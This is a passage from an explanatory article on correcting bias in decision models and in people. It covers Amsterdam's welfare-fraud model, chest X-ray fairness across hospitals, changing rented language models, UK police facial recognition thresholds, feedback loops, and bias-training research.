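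In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The gaps reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, with hardly any improvement in how often a flag was right. In November the city official in charge of social affairs ended the project, which had cost about €500,000.

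*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use. But the entry still includes the city's claim, based on tests before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Why the gaps reversed

One known fault was that the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. A model trained on such data will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high, and many will pass the city's threshold of 0.56. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not necessarily have changed which group received more of the wrong flags.

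The correction may have overshot. The city adjusted the weights until the gap closed on one set of applicants, and a different mix of applicants two years later could have needed a smaller adjustment. This could explain the reversal by nationality. The city did not reweight for sex, so overshooting is a poor explanation for the reversal by sex unless the relationship between sex and nationality among applicants had changed.

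Staff may also have judged flags differently once their findings had consequences for the applicant. This could have affected the results, because a flag counted as wrong if staff found nothing worth investigating. The pilot's gaps were in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, but this is weak evidence that the model had learned their bias, because the first model also learned from past investigations and its gaps were in the opposite direction.

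The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose, for illustration, that equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 100 people in all. A 22% difference would then mean 55 women and 45 men, and 100 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The more groups an auditor compares, the more likely a gap of this size is to appear somewhere by chance.

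The pilot could not separate these causes because the applicants and the stakes had changed at the same time. To tell them apart, the city could have run both the original and the corrected model on the same new applications. It could also have had staff judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged applications without knowing which had been flagged. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the tests would have continued to affect real people, and the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating against them.

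Even the comparison with caseworkers is open to some doubt. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two, but according to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application at the same time. The city also failed to reproduce parts of its own earlier analysis when it reran it for the journalists.

People could see how much each input raised or lowered a Smart Check score, because the model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. The city gave journalists several versions of the model, and they could enter an imaginary applicant and follow the result. But they couldn't tell from those contributions whether past investigators had judged fairly, or what an investigator would have found in the applications that nobody checked.

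### What the mathematics rules out

Reweighing had side effects even before the pilot. It narrowed the gap between nationality groups in how often applicants were wrongly flagged, but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs between measures "mathematically guaranteed" when the groups' base rates differ. The first model also wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and reweighing widened that gap.

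The figures in the table imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch nationals and 60% for others. The theorems show only that, when base rates differ, a model that makes any false positives can't equalise the false positive rate, the selection rate and the share of flags that are wrong across the two groups at the same time. Reducing one gap doesn't have to widen another, because a model that predicts better can narrow several.

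The city's chosen measure, the share of a group that the model wrongly flags, isn't subject to this conflict. It equals the group's selection rate times the share of the group's flags that are wrong. If a model flags 30% of each group and 40% of the flags are wrong, it wrongly flags 12% of each group, whatever the base rates. Other measures would still differ between the groups. With the base rates above, this model would catch 38% of the faulty applications from Dutch nationals and 30% of those from others. Among people whose applications were in order, it would wrongly flag 23% of Dutch nationals and 30% of others.

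The harm to parents resulted from this particular correction for nationality on these data. No theorem implies that such a correction must harm parents, and another method might have avoided it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about a related problem. He wrote that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular postcode.

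### Hospitals the model has not seen

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the same problem on a much larger scale than Amsterdam, which ran one pilot of one model. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The methods included ordinary training, resampling, group DRO and two kinds of adversarial training. They then ran the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

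The fairness measure was the difference between groups in the rate of errors that would delay treatment. For the diseases, this was the false negative rate. For recognising a healthy X-ray, it was the false positive rate, because a false positive there means sending an ill patient home.

Corrections worked at the original hospital. Models trained in the ordinary way had error gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. In detecting an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was about 20 points, and group DRO and adversarial training could close it while keeping overall accuracy similar. However, on the healthy X-ray task, models with smaller error gaps tended to have scores that matched the true risk less evenly across groups, as expected from the theorems on calibration.

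The team then asked whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, they calculated the correlation across models between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere. If the correlation were near 1, a hospital could use the Boston results to choose a fair model.

The correlation was 0.98 for the pairing of fluid around the lungs with age. It was −0.50 for collapsed lungs paired with the combination of sex and race, so the models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were positive but below 0.5, but overall accuracy carried over well in every case. A hospital that checked only whether an imported model was still accurate would therefore have learned little about its fairness.

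Yang and colleagues traced such changes to performance falling by different amounts in different groups. In one example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford had almost no gap between men and women there. On the Boston X-rays, its rate of wrongly classifying ill patients as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

The team froze each network and trained a probe on its activations to predict the patient's age, sex or race. Across 42 outside tests, the models whose activations revealed least about the attribute had smaller fairness gaps on average than the models that had been fairest in Boston. Among the training methods, one form of adversarial training performed best.

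A probe can't show that a network uses the information it carries about an attribute, so it is not obvious why carrying less should help. One plausible reason is that the link between an attribute and a disease varies between hospitals. A model that uses age as a shortcut may have had its errors balanced for Boston's patients, but that balance fails where age and illness are related differently. A model that can barely detect age is less exposed to this problem.

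This is the best evidence that hiding an attribute can be a lasting correction, but the results are averages. The 42 tests overlap because they share models and patients, and only one of the five outside collections recorded race. The researchers also note that sex or age can be a real cause of disease, in which case a model should use it. They advise hospitals to keep monitoring each group's results after deployment. At the time of the study, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test such models on outside data.

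### When the supplier changes the model

A hospital that installs a model knows when it installs a different one. Many organisations now rent language models instead, sending requests to a provider's computers and specifying the model by name, so they may not know when the provider changes the model behind that name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) studied whether an audit of such a model still describes it a year later.

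The models had to decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The business pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. Names suggested the founder's sex and one of six origins, and the universities were either famous (such as Harvard) or less famous (such as the University of Utah). Each model judged each of the 216 founder profiles 25 times per pitch. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 on models from five providers, for a total of 248,400 requests.

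All the models gave more money to founders from famous universities. The preference appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, and in 33 of 36 combinations when six models judged six pitches. Education is not a protected attribute and the preference may be defensible, but it is large and common enough to be useful for testing whether a measured effect lasts. The models also gave women more than men in all 16 runs.

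Of the four models tested in 2025, only a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. In a second run with exactly the same prompts, the advantage for famous universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and a similar but smaller advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared. A third run five weeks later gave nearly the same results as the second.

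There is good evidence that the effects changed overall, but only weak evidence that any particular one did. A joint test of all nine found a difference that chance would produce about once in 200 times. When Facchini allowed for the small number of names and for testing nine effects, no single change remained significant. The test also can't show whether OpenAI changed the model or only the way it runs. For 2025, the only record of which model answered is the program that sent the requests.

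Providers had replaced the other models. The table shows how much more the old and new models gave founders from famous universities, counting a refusal as zero.

| Provider | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Each successor's overall pattern of effects differed from its predecessor's. For the university effect alone, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant under the strictest correction. The older DeepSeek model funded founders from famous universities 7 percentage points more often and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave only €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the size of the investments would have concluded that the bias was shrinking.

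Nobody had tried to correct the models in these audits, but the same problem affects corrections. An employer may find an instruction that removes a gap in the decisions of one version of a rented model, but the next version may respond to it differently. New versions don't always behave differently. Facchini cites earlier work in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in management decisions. The employer can't know whether the instruction still works without repeating the test.

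Providers give limited warning of model changes. Facchini examined the documents of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and in both cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, the company gave three months instead of six. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for one Gemini model to its successor, a change it announced in its online changelog. Under New York City's law on hiring tools, an audit is valid for up to a year, so a model could change before the next audit is due.

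Facchini recommends repeating audits when the model changes rather than on a fixed schedule, and requiring providers to announce changes and identify which version produced each answer. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when the model changes, so it avoids unannounced changes.

### A correction that the police reversed

British police forces use facial recognition to search about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the program returns the most similar faces. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 such searches a month. Trained staff must compare the faces themselves, and investigators must look for other evidence before they act.

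The government asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's centre for measurement science, to test the program, which the company Cognitec makes. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The collection included the volunteer in some searches but not in others, where any match was false.

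The program scores each match for similarity and returns those that meet a threshold. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was present, and the share that returned a false match when the person was absent.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
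| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

A false match puts the person in the custody photograph at risk, and that person is usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the search picture. A higher threshold protects people in every group. At 0.90 there were no false matches, so the gap between groups in false matches disappeared. A smaller gap remained in how often the program found the right person, which was 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

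Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, but returned to the old one the following month. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias. It had also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained about losing leads. In a statement reproduced by DESIblitz, the police chiefs' lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

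The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, but the volunteers' pictures were mostly clear. Blurred pictures from security cameras probably score lower even when compared with the right person, so the higher threshold may have discarded many correct matches. Or the discarded matches may have been mostly false. To find out, the police could have followed up a sample of past searches and counted the correct matches above and below the new threshold.

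The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the Home Office summary suggests it is about 0.80 or lower. According to the summary, the program found the right person in over 99% of the test searches "at the operational setting", which corresponds to a threshold in that range in the laboratory's results. At 0.80, searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a white woman who was not in it.

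With the threshold back at its earlier setting, protection depended on the staff who check the matches, and police leaders reissued their training and guidance. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. A year later the police inspectorate published a review, which Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises from a Guardian report. Inspectors found that the program was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on one.

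Outside bodies had little chance to object when the police reversed the correction. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of it more than a year later and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

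The Home Office has chosen a replacement program from the company Idemia. In December 2025 it expected to start trials with the police early in 2026. By November 2026 it was promising, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), that forces could begin to adopt the program "from next year". That announcement also calls the program "without bias". The earlier summary described it more narrowly, as a program that police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups.

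That difference in wording matters because the old program also has such a setting. At a threshold of 0.90, it made no false matches for anyone in the test. Whether the replacement treats groups equally in practice will depend on the threshold police choose and whether they keep it when forces want more leads. The government also plans a law that would require independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. A test before adoption would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, but publishing the threshold would at least let outsiders compare it with the laboratory's results.

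### Feedback loops

A model's decisions can also affect the data for its next version. Suppose an office receives 1,000 benefit claims from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 100 claims in each group contain an error. It can check 200 claims. Its old model sends 120 checks to A and 80 to B, and within each group it picks no better than chance. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
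|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Claims checked | 120 | 80 |
| Errors found | 12 | 8 |
| Error rate in the records | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The office records every unchecked claim as correct. A model retrained on these records estimates that claims from A are 1.5 times as likely as claims from B to contain an error, although the true rates are equal. If the model has no better predictor than the group and the office checks the 200 claims with the highest scores, all the checks go to A. The next year's records will then contain about 20 errors from A and none from B. If the office instead divides its checks in proportion to the recorded errors, it repeats the split of 120 to 80, and the records seem to confirm the original bias every year.

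Facchini cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that a one-time assessment misses bias that builds up through such loops. A one-time correction can also wear off. Reweighing the first year's records would make the two groups look equally risky, which is correct in this example. But if the office retrains the model a year later on new records without reweighing them, the model will learn from whatever imbalance remained in the checks.

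Amsterdam ended its pilot before the results could enter a new training set. The police database could be part of a slower feedback loop, because a false match that leads to an arrest can add another custody photograph, and a group with more photographs in the collection has more chances of a false match with one of its members. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the make-up of both the collection and the search pictures affects who appears in the results. In its examples, whom the police search for could matter more than the program's bias.

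An office can break the loop by checking some claims at random, regardless of their scores. If it checked 100 random claims from each group, it would find about 10 errors in each, give or take three, and could see that the groups' error rates are similar. Detecting a small difference between the groups would take many more checks. Random checks also fall on people nobody had reason to suspect, and Amsterdam built its model partly to spare such people.

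## Correcting people compared with correcting models

When Amsterdam ended its pilot, caseworkers continued to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and they too had wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. An organisation that drops a biased model usually hands the decision back to people, so it needs to know how hard their biases are to correct. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has studied bias in both people and models. He and Marianne Bertrand ran an experiment on racial discrimination by employers, and he helped trace the bias in the hospital score to its cost label. He concluded that the model's bias was far easier to correct than the employers' bias.

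### Two audits

Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented résumés and gave half of them, chosen at random, a distinctively Black name. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) reports that a white name raised callbacks by 50%. The gap was wider for more skilled applicants. In a talk from the same year, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, he gives their callback rates as 10.7% with a white name and 6.7% with a Black name. The other pair of rates he gives, 8.5% and 6.19%, is a relative gap of 37%.

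The experiment took months. The researchers collected job advertisements every day, faxed their applications and set up phone numbers with voicemail before they had any data. At the end they knew that employers discriminated on average, but couldn't say which firms did and had no way to correct them. In the hospital study, the scores already existed for tens of thousands of patients. The team found the source of the bias, built a prototype without the problem and offered health systems free help to build their own. Mullainathan says many accepted.

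He gives several reasons for the difference. An auditor can change one detail in a model's input and run the model again, whereas a recruiter cannot reliably say what they would have done if Brendan had been called Jamal. Developers also have to choose a label and write it into the program, while a human resources manager may not know what they are selecting for, or may lie about it. Once someone has corrected a program, its owner can install the new version everywhere, but nobody can correct a thousand managers that way.

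The strongest part of the argument is that scrapping a biased model can leave the source of its bias untouched. Amazon abandoned a tool for screening résumés after it turned out to disadvantage women. Based on news reports, Mullainathan believes the tool predicted how Amazon's staff would respond to a résumé. If so, it had learned the bias from their decisions, and scrapping it did not change the hiring process that produced them. In Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, he compares such a model to a Geiger counter, which shouldn't be blamed for the radiation it detects.

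Mullainathan also used a simulation to show how easily developers can change a model's goal. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many places, they must by law consider only the risk that the person will flee or commit a crime. He and his colleagues trained a model on past cases to predict that risk. In the New York data, judges had released 74% of defendants. Using the model's predictions to choose the same number of defendants to release would have cut crime by about a quarter. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 40% fewer people while keeping crime at the same level.

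The first version of the model would have detained slightly more Black defendants than the judges did. The researchers then required it to release the same share of every racial group, and the reduction in crime was almost as large. The judges had detained a much larger share of Black defendants than of white ones. No one could have given them the same instruction and known in advance how it would affect crime.

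### The records an auditor would need

All of this depends on someone keeping the model and its data. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) accept that algorithms, as organisations use them today, can increase the risk of discrimination. But they argue that building an algorithm forces people to specify what they want far more exactly than human decision-makers usually do, which gives investigators something to examine. Mullainathan, one of the paper's four authors, wants the law to require companies to store every input to a model, including the data used to build and test it, and wants a well-funded regulator with trained auditors. The team expects companies to object to the cost of storage and to revealing how their models work, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Mullainathan taught at the time. Financial firms already keep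 detailed records under similar rules without publishing their trade secrets.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues make this case with a mathematical model in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. They find that a regulator who cares about equality should still let developers train the most accurate predictor they can, even on biased data, as long as the data contain some useful information. The concern for equality should affect only how people use the predictions, as in the bail simulation. When private firms build the algorithms and some want to discriminate, the best rule requires firms to disclose their algorithms but does not restrict how they train them. Under that rule, algorithms always reduce discrimination compared with purely human decisions.

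This result assumes an idealised economy in which the regulator can make good use of what firms disclose. New York City's law on hiring tools already requires audits, but official guidance appears to let vendors pool their data in a way that hides gaps within individual jobs. Nobody has shown that a real disclosure rule has the effect the theory predicts.

The proposal was also made when decision models usually had one label. A language model that ranks applicants learned mainly to predict the next word, so no line in its code defines a good applicant. An investigator would need the exact prompt and model version as well as the training data. Facchini's audits showed how hard it can be to establish which version of a rented model produced an answer.

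### Changing what people associate

Most research on correcting people has tested ways to improve their scores on the Implicit Association Test and similar measures of implicit bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, by Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. They compared each type of procedure with a neutral one and reported the difference as a statistic called g, which is measured in standard deviations.

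The procedures that worked best gave people a goal, such as responding without prejudice. They reduced implicit bias by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who went through one showed less bias than about 61% of those who did not. Procedures that directly weakened an association, such as by pairing a group with positive words, reduced bias by 0.23 standard deviations. Putting people in a good mood or affirming their values made no clear difference.

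Effects on behaviour were smaller. Directly weakening an association changed behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, so the average treated person did better than about 54% of the untreated group. Forscher and colleagues also found no sign that a drop in implicit bias caused the changes in people's stated attitudes or behaviour. If that is right, much of this research has been correcting a measured bias that has little influence on decisions. They warn that weaknesses in the measurements could have hidden such a link, and their tests suggest that the published effects on implicit bias may also be too large.

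The studies are also a poor guide to workplaces. In 82% of the samples, every participant was a university student, and researchers followed only 6.7% of the samples over time. About a third of the studies did not concern relations between social groups, since the same methods are popular in research on health and addiction.

When researchers did follow people over time, the effects usually faded fast. The review *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* describes an experiment in which Lai and colleagues tested nine procedures that had reduced implicit racial bias immediately. In one, participants imagined a white man attacking them and a Black man rescuing them. The improvements lasted between several hours and a few days.

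One course seemed to do much better. It taught 91 students several techniques, such as replacing a stereotyped reaction with a different one, picturing people who contradict the stereotype, and learning about people as individuals. Their implicit bias was still lower eight weeks later. According to *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, two larger trials confirmed that the course makes people more aware of their own bias and more concerned about it. But the health-care review points out that nobody has reproduced the lasting fall in implicit bias.

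A small trial among clinicians who treat children with sickle cell disease had a less encouraging result. According to *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias* (2025), 29 of 36 participants showed a bias in favour of white adult faces before the training, and 28 did three months afterwards. The number who showed a bias in favour of white children's faces fell from 34 to 29, but the number with a strong bias rose from 9 to 11.

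### Training people at work

Field experiments measure how people act in their jobs, which is what employers and the public care about. *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports one with 3,016 employees of a global company. Some took a short online course about bias against women, and others took a comparison course. The researchers then tracked their attitudes and their decisions at work for up to 20 weeks.

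After the course, groups that had initially been less supportive of women improved their attitudes but did not change their behaviour. Behaviour did change among people who already supported women, such as female employees in the United States, according to a summary by the Institute for Gender and the Economy.

The largest trial was in the New York City Police Department, where 14,471 officers attended a one-day course on recognising and managing implicit bias. Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, in *Implicit Bias Training for Police*, used a stepped-wedge design. Every command received the course between May 2018 and April 2019, but in random order, so the commands still waiting served as a comparison for those that had finished. The researchers checked police records for changes in the racial and ethnic make-up of stops, arrests, summonses, frisks, searches and uses of force.

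None of the estimated effects was statistically significant. However, GPB, an American public broadcaster, reports that surveys found officers understood implicit bias better and were more willing to manage it. The trial can't rule out a small effect, and the commands that trained last had only about a month of records after the training. It shows that an organisation could judge such a course a success from its surveys and still see no change in policing on the street.

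A second police evaluation relied on surveys alone. Route Fifty's *Bias Trainings for Police Don't Change Behavior* (2023) describes how Lai questioned officers before, immediately after and one month after 251 training sessions. Many called the course eye-opening. The article concludes that the training did not change behaviour, but officers reported their own behaviour, so this is weaker evidence than the New York trial.

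Training with a different aim can change what police officers do. In a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago officers, a course on how people think under pressure encouraged officers to consider more explanations for a person's actions. The trained officers used force less often, made fewer discretionary arrests and arrested fewer Black civilians, while their overall level of activity stayed the same. The gap in arrests between racial groups may not have narrowed, though, because discretionary arrests fell in general.

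### The referees

The best-known success in reducing people's bias involved no training. In May 2007, American newspapers reported a study of racial bias among professional basketball referees. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014) compared the seasons before and after the publicity and found less bias afterward.

They asked whether the difference in fouls called against Black and white players depended on who was refereeing, rather than simply counting fouls, because the two groups tend to play different roles on the court. Referees generally called more fouls against white players than against Black players, and the table shows the difference per 48 minutes of play.

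| Seasons beginning in | No white referee | Three white referees | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 2007–2010 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Before the publicity, white players did relatively better when all three referees were white. Afterwards, the referees' race made almost no difference. The researchers then adjusted for differences between individual players and referees, for home games and for whether a player started the game. They found that players had received 0.230 more fouls from referees of another race than from those of their own before the publicity, and practically no more afterwards. The original study had found a difference of 0.182 for 1991 to 2002, so the bias had not been fading on its own before the publicity.

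The evidence that the bias disappeared is suggestive but not conclusive. The change of 0.230 has a standard error of 0.130, so a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the bias had not changed. All-Black crews were also rare, so the first column of the table is based on relatively few games.

If the change was real, its cause is uncertain. League officials denied discussing the study with referees or changing their training or incentives. The share of games with a mixed crew hardly changed after 2007, and the referees who left had been no more biased than those who stayed. Pope and colleagues therefore thought that referees had corrected themselves once they knew about the bias. The version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* published in 2018 is more cautious and also mentions that players may have adapted to the news, or that referees may have responded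 to pressure from the league.

The referees learned about a measured pattern in their own profession's decisions, while a police officer on a course learns that people in general are biased. The referees' bias was also publicized nationwide, and anyone could repeat the calculation from published game statistics. These differences from the New York officers might matter, but no one has tested which of them do, and Pope and colleagues say it is unknown whether telling referees privately would have worked as well.

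Another approach changes the decisions people have to make rather than how they think. *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias* argues that training will probably fail because people can rarely notice their own implicit biases. It recommends that police forces cut back on the actions most open to bias, chiefly those that give officers the most discretion. For example, the New York police could stop accepting "furtive movements" as grounds for a frisk. This would be much more like editing a program than training people, because it would change every officer's decisions at once, provided that officers did not write down another reason instead.

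### Do people get away with being opaque?

People can be opaque in the same way as a neural network, because nobody can follow the steps from what a recruiter reads to what they decide. Recruiters' own accounts of those steps are unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. About 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. The language models whose hiring decisions changed with an applicant's name also left out a cause when they justified each decision by the applicant's qualifications.

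Some philosophers conclude that critics hold AI to a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) observe that courts and employers accept the kind of reasons people give each other in everyday life, and do not ask to inspect a judge's or a manager's brain. On this view, demanding a full account of a model's internal workings is unrealistic, and an explanation in terms of ordinary reasons should be enough.

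Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that in some situations, including automated transport, people are right to demand more transparency from algorithms than from one another.

For decisions about applicants or patients, there are practical grounds for siding with Günther and Kasirzadeh. One is that a single vendor's model may screen applicants for more than a hundred employers. Another, which comes from Mullainathan's own argument, is that a company can easily rerun its model on altered applications, so it is reasonable to ask for that test, while no recruiter could comply with an equivalent request. Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be unreasonable to reject a model merely because nobody can read its weights and then give the decision to a person whose thinking is also opaque. But everyday reasons are weak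 evidence of fairness whether they come from a person or a model, so holding both to the same low standard would not protect applicants or patients.

People may object less to bias from a model than from a person. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (2025) reviews psychological experiments in which people tolerated immoral decisions more readily from AI than from humans. In one comparison it reports, sexist decisions by a recruitment algorithm provoked less anger than the same decisions by human resources staff. If people complain less about a biased model, its owner has less reason to look for the bias.

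### How the two compare

Any comparison should use the same measure for people and models. The method of Jung and colleagues can provide one, because it compares decisions about people with similar qualifications or similar risk, whether an official or a program made them. The human and algorithmic results so far cannot be compared directly, because a drop of 0.29 standard deviations on a reaction-time test and an 84% reduction in excess illness at equal risk scores measure different things.

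Mullainathan's two audits also differ in more than the kind of decision-maker. One covered many employers who did not know about the experiment, and the other covered a single product whose manufacturer cooperated. Correcting every hiring model on the market would probably be much harder than correcting that one product's score. An employer who wanted to correct ten recruiters could hide the names on résumés and compare each recruiter's decisions, which is much easier than reforming a national labour market.

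Even so, causes are generally easier to find in models. The résumé experiment showed that names affected callbacks, but it could not show whether employers disliked Black applicants, expected them to perform worse or reacted to the names without noticing. The hospital team could replace one label with another and see the bias shrink. But this advantage depends on access to more than a model's decisions. The researchers who studied pymetrics had millions of them and still could not say where the racial gaps came from.

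Models are also easier to change than people, but changing a model can go wrong in ways that training a person usually does not. Penalising one shortcut can make a network rely more on another, and a correction can worsen the decisions it was meant to improve. Bias courses for people mostly seem to have too little effect to do much harm of this kind.

A corrected model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them, while most laboratory effects on people vanish within days. But the model's results can still change. The gaps in Amsterdam's corrected model reversed when it was used on new applicants, whereas the improvement among the referees, if it was real, lasted at least four seasons.

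The clearest advantage of correcting a model is that the correction can reach every decision at once. New York needed a year to put its officers through a one-day course, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight. But a supplier can introduce a new bias just as quickly, and a user can withdraw a correction. British police leaders, for example, raised the threshold of their face-search program and lowered it again a month later. A model's mistakes can also spread to everyone who uses it, so ten firms that use one model may all reject the same people, while ten recruiters with different prejudices may each reject different people.

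Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, discuss algorithms already used in American criminal justice. Judges make many mistakes, which leaves plenty of room for a good algorithm to do better. But algorithms are fragile because their success depends on design choices that developers often get wrong.

One such problem affects bail. The data show only how released defendants behaved, and judges may have noticed things that nobody recorded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 whose families came to court, a fact missing from the files, and 6 of them commit a crime. Of the 40 kept in jail, 16 would have committed one if released. A model trained on the released defendants would estimate the risk for all 100 at 10%, but the true figure is 22%. In his talk, Mullainathan acknowledges that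 his bail study had to deal with this problem, and the size of the benefits it found depends on how well it did so.

He also limits his argument to certain kinds of decision. An algorithm works, he says, when a single measurable variable captures nearly everything people want from the decision. Bail comes close because the law restricts what the judge may consider, whereas a parole board must weigh much more than the risk of another crime. Hiring and welfare decisions often look more like parole, since staff disagree about what makes a good employee or a suspicious application. His claim that algorithms are easier to correct is therefore most convincing where people already agree on what a correct decision would be.

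### Bias that passes from a model to its users

In most organisations, people see a model's output when they make decisions, and they may adopt its errors. This section has so far compared people and models only as alternatives.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), volunteers classified images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased. Some saw recommendations from an AI system that was wrong about one particular kind of sample. They made the AI's mistakes more often than volunteers who worked alone, and continued to make them after the recommendations stopped. The samples had nothing to do with race or sex, the volunteers were not doctors, and the experiment did not establish how long the habit would last. But it shows that switching off a biased model may not restore the judgements people would have made without it.

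People can also pick up a bias that a model learned from other people and amplified. Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their participants looked at groups of faces and judged whether most were happy or sad. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time, which was slightly too often. A neural network trained on their answers answered "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the network's answers gradually became more likely to answer "sad". Seeing other people's answers did not have as strong an effect.

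The researchers also found the effect in social judgements. After participants saw pictures of financial managers from an image generator that overrepresented white men, they more often chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. The influence can also be helpful, as participants who worked with an accurate algorithm made better judgements.

A hiring experiment at the University of Washington shows how strongly a biased model can influence the people using it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates for 16 occupations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose all the groups at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations sometimes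 swayed even people who thought poorly of them. Participants who took an Implicit Association Test beforehand became up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against stereotypes about race and status, so a reminder of bias just before a decision may help briefly.

These results cast doubt on a common safeguard, having a person review every recommendation. In the hospital case, doctors had the final say but corrected little of the score's bias. Replacing a biased hiring model may not be enough either, because recruiters may have adopted some of its preferences. The employer should therefore compare its recruiters' unaided choices with those they made before they used the model. If it trains the new model on their recent decisions, that model can learn the old one's bias.
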